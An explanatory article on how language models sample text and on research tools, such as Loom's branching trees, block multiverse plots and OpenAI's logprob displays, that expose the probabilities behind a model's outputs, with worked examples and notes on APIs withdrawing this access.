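# Branching Interfaces and Token-Probability Displays as Instruments for Studying Language Models

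## How a language model turns one prompt into many possible texts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each unit of text in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot user sees only one reply, although the model's probabilities allowed for many others, and two kinds of tool reveal more of them. Token-probability displays show the probabilities the model calculated for each unit of a text. Branching interfaces, of which Loom is the best known, generate several texts that continue the same prompt and keep them side by side in a tree. Enthusiasts began building such trees with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and researchers have since used both kinds of tool to study how models behave.

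### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm selects by how often they occur in a large body of text. Common words are usually single tokens and rare words are split into several, so a tool that displays token probabilities may show three or four numbers for one unusual surname.

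For any given text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed sum. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that all the values are positive and sum to one. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution. In Barolo's illustration, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", leaving 78% spread over thousands of other tokens. By contrast, *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), an early paper on branching interfaces, reports that the top token often has a probability above 99% where a passage has essentially one correct next step.

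Calculating the probabilities of possible next tokens does not involve chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken* that the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), input and numerical conditions produce the same distribution every time. Commercial services do not always hold those conditions fixed, and the way they batch requests can shift the probabilities slightly. But the main source of variety is the separate procedure that picks a token after the calculation.

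### The sampling loop

To produce a text, software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. It repeats these steps until it reaches a length limit or draws a special token that marks the end. Each run of the model outputs only a probability distribution for the next token, which depends on every token already in place.

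Two steps are enough to show why one prompt yields different texts. This example uses invented numbers and an unrealistically small vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "The letter was from her" and only the following tokens are possible.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| mother (0.5) | full stop (0.4) | 0.200 |
| mother (0.5) | comma (0.35) | 0.175 |
| mother (0.5) | and (0.25) | 0.125 |
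| late (0.3) | husband (0.8) | 0.240 |
| late (0.3) | father (0.2) | 0.060 |
| bank (0.2) | full stop (0.6) | 0.120 |
| bank (0.2) | manager (0.4) | 0.080 |

The software lays the first-token probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudo-random number. A draw of 0.41 falls in the first half and gives "mother", while 0.62 gives "late". From then on, the two runs draw from different distributions. The next token has an 80% chance of being "husband" after "late" and no chance after "mother". One text is now about an ordinary family letter and the other about a letter from a dead man, and the rest of each story has to follow from that.

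Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, does not always produce the most likely text. In the table, it produces "mother" followed by a full stop, which has a probability of 0.20, while "late husband" has a probability of 0.24.

Nobody could print such a table for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but there are still far too many plausible ones for anyone to read.

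### Temperature

Most tools let the user reshape the distribution before the draw. The usual control is temperature, written T, which divides every logit before softmax converts it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traces the technique to work from 1985 and cites later analyses in which lower temperatures improved the quality of generated text but reduced its diversity.

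Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case: a customer-support program with four possible next tokens, each of which begins a different action.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.869 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.087 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.043 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which total 19.125, so the first option has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125 = 0.637. At T = 0.5 each logit doubles before the exponential is applied, so the first exponential becomes exp(5), about 148.4, out of a total of about 170.8. The most likely option goes from roughly three times as likely as the second to ten times as likely. The probability of the last option in the table, "deny_request", falls even more sharply, from about 1 draw in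 50 to fewer than 1 in 1,000.

These differences compound over a longer text. If a program sampled from this same distribution at 20 positions in a row, it would pick the top token every time in about 1 in 8,300 runs at T = 1 and about 1 in 17 runs at T = 0.5.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged, so it is the natural setting for studying that distribution. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so software generally treats that setting as greedy decoding. Another common control, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.9 and T at 1, the support program could never deny a request, however many times someone ran it. Samples are therefore evidence about the model and its settings together.

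### Base models and tuned models

Developers train a base model on a vast amount of existing text, only to predict the next token. Barolo explains that such a model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Given the line "Write a poem about trees", it may produce a poem, or it may produce a second and third assignment, as if the line came from a school worksheet, because documents of both kinds exist.

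A tuned model is a base model that has had further training to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences. Developers typically train it first on example requests with good responses, then use people's ratings of its outputs to make the kind of answer raters prefer more likely. A tuned model still computes a next-token distribution, and software still samples from it in the same loop, but the probabilities are different. After the line about trees, most of the probability is now on the openings of poems. Sometimes it is concentrated on very few openings, which users of these tools came to call mode collapse.

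The GPT-3 that people first used was a base model. It had no fixed assistant character, and only the prompt indicated what kind of document it was continuing.

### GPT-3 through a text box

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users in June 2020 through a private beta of its API, which let their software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) described the API as a "text in, text out" interface. These users could also work in the Playground, a web page with a large text box, a Submit button and a column of settings.

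Twilio's tutorial *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (August 2020) describes a session in which the user types "Python is" and presses Submit, and the model adds text after the prompt, 64 tokens by default. Pressing Submit again adds more text to the end. To get a different continuation, the user deletes the generated text and submits the prompt again, so the first version is gone before the second appears. A later version of the interface had a Regenerate button. MakeUseOf tried it on a request for podcasting advice and got the same answer every time at temperature 0 and varied answers at temperature 1.

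Many people without access to the API used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of the model and let players undo a passage and retry it. In both AI Dungeon and the Playground, users worked with one prompt and one continuation at a time. Willison, an experienced user, introduced the Playground on his weblog in 2022 and told readers that only the text box and the Submit button mattered. He said he used the default settings for 99% of his own queries.

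### What one sample hides

A single continuation does not show how likely it was. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, reports 157 tests that Douglas Summers-Stay ran for them in August 2020, most of them at two settings. In one story, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours bleach into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked the continuation a success. At temperature 0.7, with some other settings also changed, the drinker took a gulp and then another, and it tasted fine, which they marked as flawed.

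Each verdict is based on one continuation per setting. The untroubled drinker might be the typical outcome at 0.7 or might turn up in one run out of fifty, and the printed text can't show which. Temperature 0 doesn't solve this problem. Marcus and Davis describe it as returning the most probable result, but that is true only of each token, not of the whole text, as the letter example shows. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum thread from the same period, pointed out that if greedy decoding gets a question wrong, temperature 0 will return the wrong answer on every run, even where sampling at temperature 1 and ranking the results would almost always find the right one. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that they had picked prompts for difficulty and dropped those that AI Dungeon handled well, and they called their totals (71 successes, 70 failures, 16 flawed)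 "essentially meaningless".

Running a prompt several times can reveal kinds of output that a single run would miss. For the blog post *GPT-3* (2020), a user asked the model for story openings with slightly different prompts, ran each prompt five times and printed every result. In 4 of 24 tries the output was something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Someone who ran one prompt once would probably have seen a story and had no reason to expect anything else. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, whom Synced (2020) quoted after one of his GPT-3 texts had circulated widely, also said that a serious assessment needs many trials per task.

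### Two ways to see more

A probability display takes its figures directly from the model's distribution. At each position in a text, it shows the probability of the token that is there, and usually those of the most likely alternatives, so a reader can tell whether a word was nearly certain or came up by chance. The figures are as exact as the service's arithmetic, and they show how likely a rare option is without anyone having to sample until it appears. However, each figure covers only one token. In the letter example, a display would show that "late" had a 30% chance, but not what story would follow if the software chose it.

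A tree interface lets a user see where different continuations lead by generating them. Reynolds and McDonell describe the principle of sampling repeatedly from one input, keeping all the diverging continuations, and extending each in turn. The resulting tree shows longer stretches of text but gives only imprecise estimates of how probable they are. It holds a small sample of an enormous number of possible texts, so ten branches of a story in which nobody dies do not establish that a death is unlikely.

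### The interest from AI safety

The thread on GPT-3's "replication crisis" ran on LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about the dangers of advanced AI for years before GPT-3. Its opening post warned that casual users were retrying until they got a good reply, and that keeping the entire distribution of replies would be better science. One participant complained that AI Dungeon did not save the tree of edits and rerolls, so even a full transcript showed only the impressive version.

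People who study AI safety had particular reasons to want that tree of possible texts. A base model will continue a letter by a saint or by a poisoner, so one menacing passage is little evidence about the model until someone knows how often such passages arise and from which prompts. Some early users went further and treated the output as a distribution over possible worlds and characters. Safety researchers also need many samples to catch rare behavior. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, 100 independent tests will miss it entirely more than a third of the time. It takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

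In 2020, the harm at issue was mostly bad text. Developers have since built models into agents, programs that parse a model's output into actions such as database queries or refunds. Hydari and Iqbal trace how one sampled token can change an agent's action and then the outcome for a customer. Their toy program denies a request in roughly 1 of 50 draws at temperature 1. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 such requests a day would refuse about 190 of them, compared with about eight at temperature 0.5.

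## Displays of token probabilities

OpenAI's Playground had a "Show probabilities" setting that colored each generated token by the probability the model had assigned it, without changing what the model wrote. Clicking a token opened a list of the alternatives at that position.

### The colored text

The setting had four values: off, most likely, least likely and full spectrum. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, contains many screenshots in the full-spectrum style. Green marks the most probable tokens and red the least probable, and a dropdown menu lists the top tokens at one position with their percentages. In *Accessing probabilities of all tokens in a response*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, saahil described clicking on words anywhere in a reply to see their probabilities and the top five options, and asked how to get the same figures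 from the API.

A green token is one the model would probably produce again from the same point. A red token was improbable, so the text could easily have continued differently there. Red doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake. A character's surname, for example, is nearly always improbable because thousands of others would have worked as well. Green often reflects spelling more than content. Conjecture mentions the second half of a word as a case where every reasonable token has a very high probability. A three-token surname may therefore appear as one red token followed by two green ones, since the first token largely determines the rest.

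Color scales differ between tools. A teaching tool from USC (2026) uses a scale from dark green for high probabilities to orange for low ones, and prints a log of the generated words underneath. GLTR, an earlier tool for spotting machine-written text, colors words by their rank in the model's list. Words with the same rank can have very different probabilities, since a top-ranked token may have a probability of 8% in one place and above 99% in another.

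Sampling settings can also affect the displayed probabilities. USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), a classroom exercise, has students check that temperature is 1 and top-k is 50 before they look at the ten most likely next words from TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely tokens. A tool that applies such settings before displaying the probabilities will show different percentages from one that displays the model's own distribution.

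### From a log probability to a percentage

Programs get token probabilities through the API. *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial that OpenAI has since archived, explains the two request settings for chat models. The `logprobs` setting makes the API return the log probability of each token in the reply, and `top_logprobs` sets how many of the most likely tokens it returns at each position, with their log probabilities. The maximum was 5 when the tutorial came out, and OpenAI later raised it to 20.

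A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability, so raising e to that power recovers the probability:

p = e^logprob

| Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −0.105 | 90% |
| −0.693 | 50% |
| −2.303 | 10% |
| −4.605 | 1% |
| −6.908 | 0.1% |

No probability exceeds 1, so a logprob is never positive. Each further drop of 2.303 divides the probability by ten.

In the tutorial's first example, gpt-4o-mini sorts news headlines into four categories: technology, politics, sports and art. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model replied "Art", with a logprob of −0.0281, or 97.23%. The runner-up, "Sports", had a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39%. Tokens that the list did not show shared the remaining 1.38%, almost as much as "Sports". OpenAI suggests that a program could tag articles automatically when the top probability is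 above some threshold and send the rest to a person.

### Two heights for one mountain

Some websites give the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, as 1,622 meters, while others give 1,611, which agrees with a GPS-based survey from 2016. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a tuned model, completed the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" with "1,611m" in the Playground. The answer is correct but doesn't indicate that some sources give a different height.

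The model wrote "1" and the comma as separate tokens, and the two heights part ways at the next position:

| Token after "1," | Probability |
|---|---|
| 611 | 75.29% |
| 622 | 23.68% |
| 613 | 0.13% |
| All others | 0.90% |

Nearly one in four runs that reached this point would give the outdated height at temperature 1, but none would at temperature 0.

The writer concludes that the model learned both heights from its training data. This is very plausible because the second option matches a published figure to the meter, while 613 has almost no probability. The writer acknowledges in passing that instruction tuning can shift the percentages. The wording of the prompt can too, so it would be a mistake to read them as the shares of websites that give each height.

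GPT-4o, a later model, gave 611 a probability of 99.3% and 622 a probability of 0.7%. The writer then asked it the same question 500 times at temperature 1 and got the old height, 1,622, 6 times. The probabilities predict 3.5 times on average, so 6 is well within the range expected by chance. Someone who asked ten times would have had about a 7% chance of seeing 1,622, whereas the API returned the probability of 622 in one call.

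Then the writer put an irrelevant sentence in front of the question: "There is $1,622 in my bank account." The probability of 622 rose to 67.9% and that of 611 fell to 32.1%. The ratio of the correct height's probability to the outdated one's fell from about 142:1 to about 1:2, roughly a 300-fold change. In ChatGPT, the same prompt produced the wrong height and a cheerful remark on how well it matched the bank balance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, did not make this error with the bank balance, but it gave 1,622 when the writer asked for a table of Australian states with their highest elevations. A probability from one of these displays therefore applies only to the exact text that precedes the token.

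### Surprisal and entropy

Two quantities from information theory summarize what a display shows. The surprisal of a token measures how unexpected it was:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Dividing the API's logprob by −0.693 reverses its sign and converts it to bits, which gives the surprisal.

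Entropy is the average surprisal at a position, with each possible token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the letter example from the previous section, three tokens could follow "The letter was from her".

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| late | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| bank | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.46 |

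The last column adds up to an entropy of 1.49 bits (before rounding). The maximum for three options is 1.58 bits, when all three tokens are equally likely. If the software draws "late", the next position has only two options, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.72 bits.

Surprisal measures how improbable the sampled token was, while entropy measures how widely the probability was spread across possible tokens before sampling. Branching is most useful for exploring alternatives where entropy is high, because resampling at a position with almost no entropy nearly always returns the same token.

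Calculating entropy exactly requires the whole distribution, but an API returns only the most probable tokens. In the mountain example, the missing 0.90% must be spread over tokens that each have at most 0.13%, so the entropy is at least 0.90 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is at most 1.02 bits, which it would reach if the remainder were spread evenly. The range is much wider for Barolo's prompt "The study found that", where the four listed words cover just 22% of the probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy could be anywhere from 4.8 to 13.4 bits.

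### The probability of a sequence

A single position rarely answers the question a reader has, which is usually about a phrase or a sentence. The chain rule of probability extends the figures to longer text. The probability that a model will continue a prompt with a particular sequence is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

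P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is given the prompt "When the door opened, she saw" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a", then 0.5 to "man", then 0.9 to "standing". The probability that it continues with "a man standing" is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Once the software has sampled "a", the probability that "man standing" will follow is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is also 0.27 divided by 0.6.

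With logprobs, the multiplication becomes addition: −0.511 − 0.693 − 0.105 = −1.309, and e^−1.309 is 0.27. Software adds logprobs because the product of hundreds of probabilities can become too small for a computer to store accurately.

Each added token with a probability below 1 lowers the joint probability of the text, so even a text that is green from start to finish may be very improbable as a whole. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. Comparing replies by joint probability therefore favors shorter ones. OpenAI mentions the average logprob per token as a common alternative for ranking texts. In the door example, this average is −0.436. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average, which here is 1.55. The model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 1.55 equally likely tokens. Perplexity makes texts of different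 lengths comparable, but it can hide a single very unlikely token among many predictable ones.

### Block multiverse plots

Text colored by token probability shows the probabilities along one path, while a block multiverse plot shows them along many. The plot draws each possible token as a block whose height represents the probability of the whole sequence through that token. The blocks for the first token form a column. Each block's possible successors are stacked to its right, and their combined height is no greater than the block's.

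These additional probabilities for the door example are also invented. The first token is "a" (0.6), "her" (0.3) or "nothing" (0.1). After "a" comes "man" (0.5), "dog" (0.3) or "letter" (0.2), and after "a man" comes "standing" (0.9) or a full stop (0.1).

| Sequence | Height in the full plot | Height after zooming in on "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| a man | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| a man standing | 0.27 | 0.45 |
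| a man (full stop) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| a dog | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| a letter | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| her | 0.30 | outside the view |
| nothing | 0.10 | outside the view |

Blocks soon become too thin to read, so the user can zoom in on one. The program then renormalizes the probabilities by stretching the selected block to the full height of the plot and scaling everything to its right by the same factor. For the block "a" in the table, this means dividing each height by 0.6. The new heights are the probabilities given that the text has already begun with "a". A user who forgets that the plot is zoomed in would read the probability of "a man standing" as 0.45, when its probability from the original prompt is 0.27.

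Loom, the tree interface, includes a block multiverse plot, and socketteer's public code repository for the program, *loom*, lists the steps for using it. The user clicks a button labeled "Wavefunction", types a prompt, chooses a model and clicks "Propagate" to draw the blocks. Clicking a block zooms in on it, and clicking "Propagate" again extends the plot from there. The user can also enter a "ground truth" continuation, such as the actual next words in a book, and the program colors its blocks black. The height of the black path shows how likely the model was to reproduce that text. Conjecture used block multiverse plots to compare a base model with a tuned one on the question "Are bugs real?".

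Drawing the blocks involves no sampling, but it takes many calculations. Following five alternatives at each of six positions requires 3,906 next-token distributions, and a seventh position raises the total to 19,531. A plot therefore covers a few tokens in detail and omits the least likely branches. If a block's successors do not fill its height, the gap shows the combined probability of the omitted branches.

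A program that stores the probabilities can also recalculate them for other settings. In a forum post, vitaliya describes a "holographeme", a probability graph that can be reweighted for a new temperature or a smaller top-k without running the model again, and that reports how much probability remains unaccounted for. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. In the mountain example, the ratio of 611 to 622 is 3.18 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it is 3.18², or about 10.1, and the probability of 622, the outdated height, falls from about 24% to 9%.

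### generAItor's beam-search tree

Beam search also limits the number of paths by extending several candidate texts in parallel and keeping only the most probable ones. The number it keeps is called the beam width. In the letter example, a beam width of 2 keeps "mother" (0.5) and "late" (0.3) after the first token and drops "bank". Of the five ways to extend these two, it keeps "late husband" (0.24) and "mother" with a full stop (0.20). Beam search finds the most probable pair of tokens, which greedy decoding missed, but it discards every letter from the bank, although their total probability was 0.2.

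Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues built the tool generAItor around beam search and described it in a 2024 paper. Programs that use beam search normally show only the highest-scoring text and discard the other candidates. generAItor draws the candidates as a tree that the user can explore, compare and edit, with additional panels for particular tasks. The user can also train the model further on the edited text, so that later trees reflect the changes. A block multiverse plot is better for judging how the probability divides, because its block heights are proportional to probability. The beam-search tree is easier to read as text and extends further ahead, since it follows only a few branches at each step.

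Spinner and colleagues evaluated the tool with a case study on gender bias, a qualitative user study, and a measurement of how well the model adapted to a few examples of edited text. They report that the case study gave insights beyond those of established template-based methods, which typically compare a model's predictions for a gap in a fixed sentence. A tree also includes the words that follow, so it can show differences that emerge later in the sentence. The user study supports the claim that people can work with the tree, but it does not measure whether they draw more accurate conclusions about the model than they would from a plain list of outputs.

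Beam search limits those conclusions because it selects for high probability. The tree is therefore not a random sample of what the model would write, and the search tends to prune rare continuations, including important ones.

### Where the figures mislead

Most displays list only the few most likely tokens at each position. When the top token has 99% of the probability, the list omits little. In open-ended text, the listed tokens may cover less than half of the probability, and an opening that would lead to a harmful reply in one run out of a hundred might rank too low to appear. Subtracting the sum of the listed percentages from 100% gives the missing probability, which is worth checking before concluding that a model "would never" write something.

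A list of token probabilities can split one meaning across several tokens. In OpenAI's tutorial, "Technology" appears as both the first and second options for one headline, probably because one of the tokens includes a space that the page does not show. For another headline, the second option after "Politics" is "Polit", a shorter token that can begin the same word. These duplicates have tiny probabilities, but duplicates with larger probabilities can change which answer appears most likely. If a model gives "No" 35%, "Yes" 22%, "yes" 20% and "Yeah" 9%, "No" is the top token even though the affirmative answers total 51%.

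In a subtler case, from the tutorial's section on autocomplete, gpt-4o-mini has to complete the fragment "My least favorite TV". It gives "show" 56.18% and "My" 43.75%. The tutorial's program classes "show" as a low-confidence suggestion because it is below 60%, and the text explains that it is hard to know what the user will say. But "My" is the first word of the fragment, so the model was probably about to repeat the sentence from the beginning, and "show" may well have followed "TV" in that version too. If so, much of the apparent uncertainty is about the format of the reply. The percentages alone cannot settle the question, but generating a few continuations from each token would.

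Identical requests to a commercial API may return slightly different values. The developer of *LLM Token Tree*, a web tool that overlays repeated runs of gpt-4o-mini, notes that the logprobs seem to change even when the random seed is fixed. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user of OpenAI's forum calls the returned values "flaky, quantized, error-prone". Both reports are informal and include no measurements, so they do not establish how large the variation is. Its effect would be largest where two tokens are nearly tied. If the gap between two tokens' logits shifts by 0.1, a tie at 50% becomes 52.5% to 47.5%, while a token at 99.3% moves by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Near a tie, such a shift can change which token ranks first and, at temperature 0, all the text that follows. Repeating the request several times and reporting the range is a simple precaution.

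The probability of a token is different from the probability that a statement is true, though the two are easily confused. For example, the probability of "622" changed with the writer's bank balance, which has no effect on the height of Mount Bartle Frere. OpenAI makes a similar point in its tutorial by asking a model whether an article about Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician, contains enough information to answer certain questions fully. For two questions that the article covers only in part, the model answered "False" with a probability of 99.14% in one case and "True" with 99.59% in the other. OpenAI comments that the figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether it is correct.

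Token probabilities can be statistically related to whether a model's answers are correct. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Tuning can weaken this calibration. Researchers have to test the model on many questions with known answers to measure it, because no single display can show it.

The figures also don't explain why the model preferred a token. The logprobs in Google's Gemini API give the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives, which are only the result of the model's calculation, although Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, told developers when Google added the feature that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In the mountain example, the list shows that the model gives two heights a substantial probability, but the writer traced this to conflicting websites by researching the sources.

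### Which APIs still return log probabilities

By late 2026, the newest commercial models provided less information about token probabilities than GPT-3 had. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by setting reasoning effort to "none". They cannot do so in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither of those models can return logprobs. Providers restrict this kind of output partly for security.

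Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the probability of each answer token depends on that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning leads to 1,611 meters in three out of four runs and to 1,622 in the other. A display might then show the final number at nearly 100% on every run, whichever number the model reached. A researcher would have to run the model many times and count the answers to find the 75–25 split.

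OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the models in several of the examples above, on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. It will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, with GPT-6 Sol as the replacement.

A documented option for returning token probabilities may not work in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from early 2026, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but gave a server error when a developer requested two or more alternatives. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 then worked with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A display without alternatives can show that "611" had a probability of 75%, but not that "622" had nearly all of the remaining 25%.

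Access to base models has declined more. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI withdrew davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, the tuned model in Conjecture's comparison. OpenAI later listed September 28, 2026 on its *Deprecations* page as the shutdown date for the replacement base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, and for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which produced the 75.29% figure for Mount Bartle Frere. The Playground page that displayed that figure had already carried a notice that OpenAI would remove the page from the menu in January 2025. According to *Word Guessing Machines?*, an undated course note from Zero To Mastery, the Playground no longer offers the probability view that the lesson relies on.

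Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, but its newer models soon stopped returning them. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user reported losing them on 2.5 as well. It is therefore worth testing the exact model and service before planning a study on Gemini 2.5.

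Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where they can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary instead of only 5 or 20. No provider can withdraw the model halfway through a study. Loom's instructions explain how to run a compressed copy of Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, on a personal computer. Compression alters the probabilities somewhat, so a researcher who reports them needs to name the exact file as well as the model.

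## Loom and other tree interfaces

Loom keeps every continuation a user generates and records where in the text it began. It stores each segment of text in a node. In Loom's *glossary / ontology*, a child node continues the text of its parent, and siblings are different continuations of the same parent. A path is the joined text of all the nodes from the root of the tree to the node the user has selected. When the user generates from a node, its path becomes the prompt.

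### One session

Suppose an investigator wants to know how a base model continues stories about mistakes at work, and in particular whether the characters own up to them. The investigator opens a new tree and types this into the root node: "At three in the morning the nurse realized she had given the patient in bed 9 the wrong dose. She". After setting the temperature to 1, the length to 20 tokens and the number of children to four, the investigator presses G to generate. Loom adds four child nodes (the texts here are invented):

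| Child | Text |
|---|---|
| A | picked up the phone and asked for the doctor on duty. |
| B | looked at the chart for a while, then wrote down the dose she should have given. |
| C | had been awake since the previous afternoon. |
| D | told herself that it was only a few milligrams. |

In A the nurse reports the error, and in B she falsifies the record. C and D leave open what she does. The Playground would have shown the investigator only one of these four texts at a time.

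The investigator selects B and presses G again. The model receives the original prompt plus the text of B, so the four new nodes all continue a story in which the nurse has already falsified the chart. In one of them a colleague notices the handwriting, and in another the patient dies and nobody asks questions. These nodes show what tends to follow a cover-up, but they add no evidence about how often the nurse attempts one.

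The investigator presses R to return to the root and generates more children there, or moves to C and D to see how the undecided stories turn out. All the earlier text stays where it was.

An investigator can also branch from the middle of a node. If they split B after the words "looked at the chart for a while, then", Loom turns the text before the split into a parent and the text after it into its child, and new continuations start from the parent. If most of these continuations also end in a false entry, that ending was already likely by the word "then". If the nurse picks up the phone in most of them, the cover-up depended on the words that came next. Researchers later automated this procedure, which they call resampling.

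### Views, edits and memory

Loom's read view displays one path as continuous text, like a word processor. The tree view draws the nodes and their connections, and the user can zoom out to see the shape of the whole tree. Loom also records which nodes the user has visited, so an investigator can see which alternatives nobody has read yet. A linear window doesn't show that alternatives exist.

Large trees are hard to navigate, so Loom lets the user hoist a node, which makes it the temporary root of the map and hides everything outside its subtree. In the nurse example, hoisting B would leave only the cover-up stories on the map. Hoisting changes only the map, so the text box still shows the whole path and the model still receives the text before the hoisted node.

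Bookmarks are named pointers to nodes, and the user can jump forward and back between them with two keys. An investigator could bookmark every node where the nurse confesses and then read those nodes in sequence, even if they are on distant branches. Reynolds and McDonell also describe tags, which can apply to many nodes at once, and a search function that covers the whole tree, one subtree or only the text leading up to a node. Searching a subtree for "doctor" is a quick way to find the stories where the nurse calls for help.

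Editing lets an investigator change one detail and compare the results. socketteer's keyboard shortcuts include one that saves an edited node as a new sibling, which keeps the model's wording next to the altered version. The investigator could change "a few milligrams" to "a few grams" in D, generate ten children from each version and count the confessions. Another shortcut steps through the alternatives to a single token and inserts the chosen one, so the user can continue from another token on the probability list without waiting for it to be sampled.

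Editing a node in place is riskier because any existing children are continuations of the old wording, and a later reader who sees them under the new wording could easily misinterpret them.

Merging joins a node to its parent or its children, mostly to tidy up, since a long passage that never forks is easier to handle as one node. Writers also merge in a looser sense, by combining ideas from two branches into one passage. Reynolds and McDonell thought people still did this better than language models. The model never generated the combined passage as a whole, so the passage should not count as a sample of the model's output.

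Per-node memory is text that goes to the model without appearing in the story. It was originally meant to make up for how little text GPT-3 could take in. According to Loom's glossary, the prompt includes only the last 6,000 characters of the path (roughly 1,500 tokens), although the text box displays all of it. The opening of a long story therefore drops out of the prompt without any visible change. If the nurse's mistake was on the first page and the investigator is now on the tenth, the model no longer has that information unless a later passage or the memory mentions it.

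Each node can have its own memory, so an investigator can keep the visible story constant and vary one hidden fact, such as whether the hospital fired the last nurse who reported an error. Someone who reads only the visible text couldn't explain why the continuations differ, so anyone who publishes a tree should publish the memory with it.

### Origins in linear writing with GPT-3

Reynolds and McDonell described the interface in a February 2021 paper as the product of several months of prototypes. They and their users had been writing with GPT-3 as an ordinary linear assistant. As the users looked for faster ways to work with the model and organize its ideas, it became clear that a branching tree would suit them better. Reynolds and McDonell also published the paper in the workshop proceedings of that year's ACM conference on intelligent user interfaces. It calls the program a "multiversal"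 writing interface and does not use the name Loom, under which socketteer released the code.

The paper reports that five beta users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of linear and branching stories with GPT-3. Three of them described feeling a creative freedom they had not imagined before. Reynolds and McDonell thought these results left "no doubt" about the power of language models as writing assistants.

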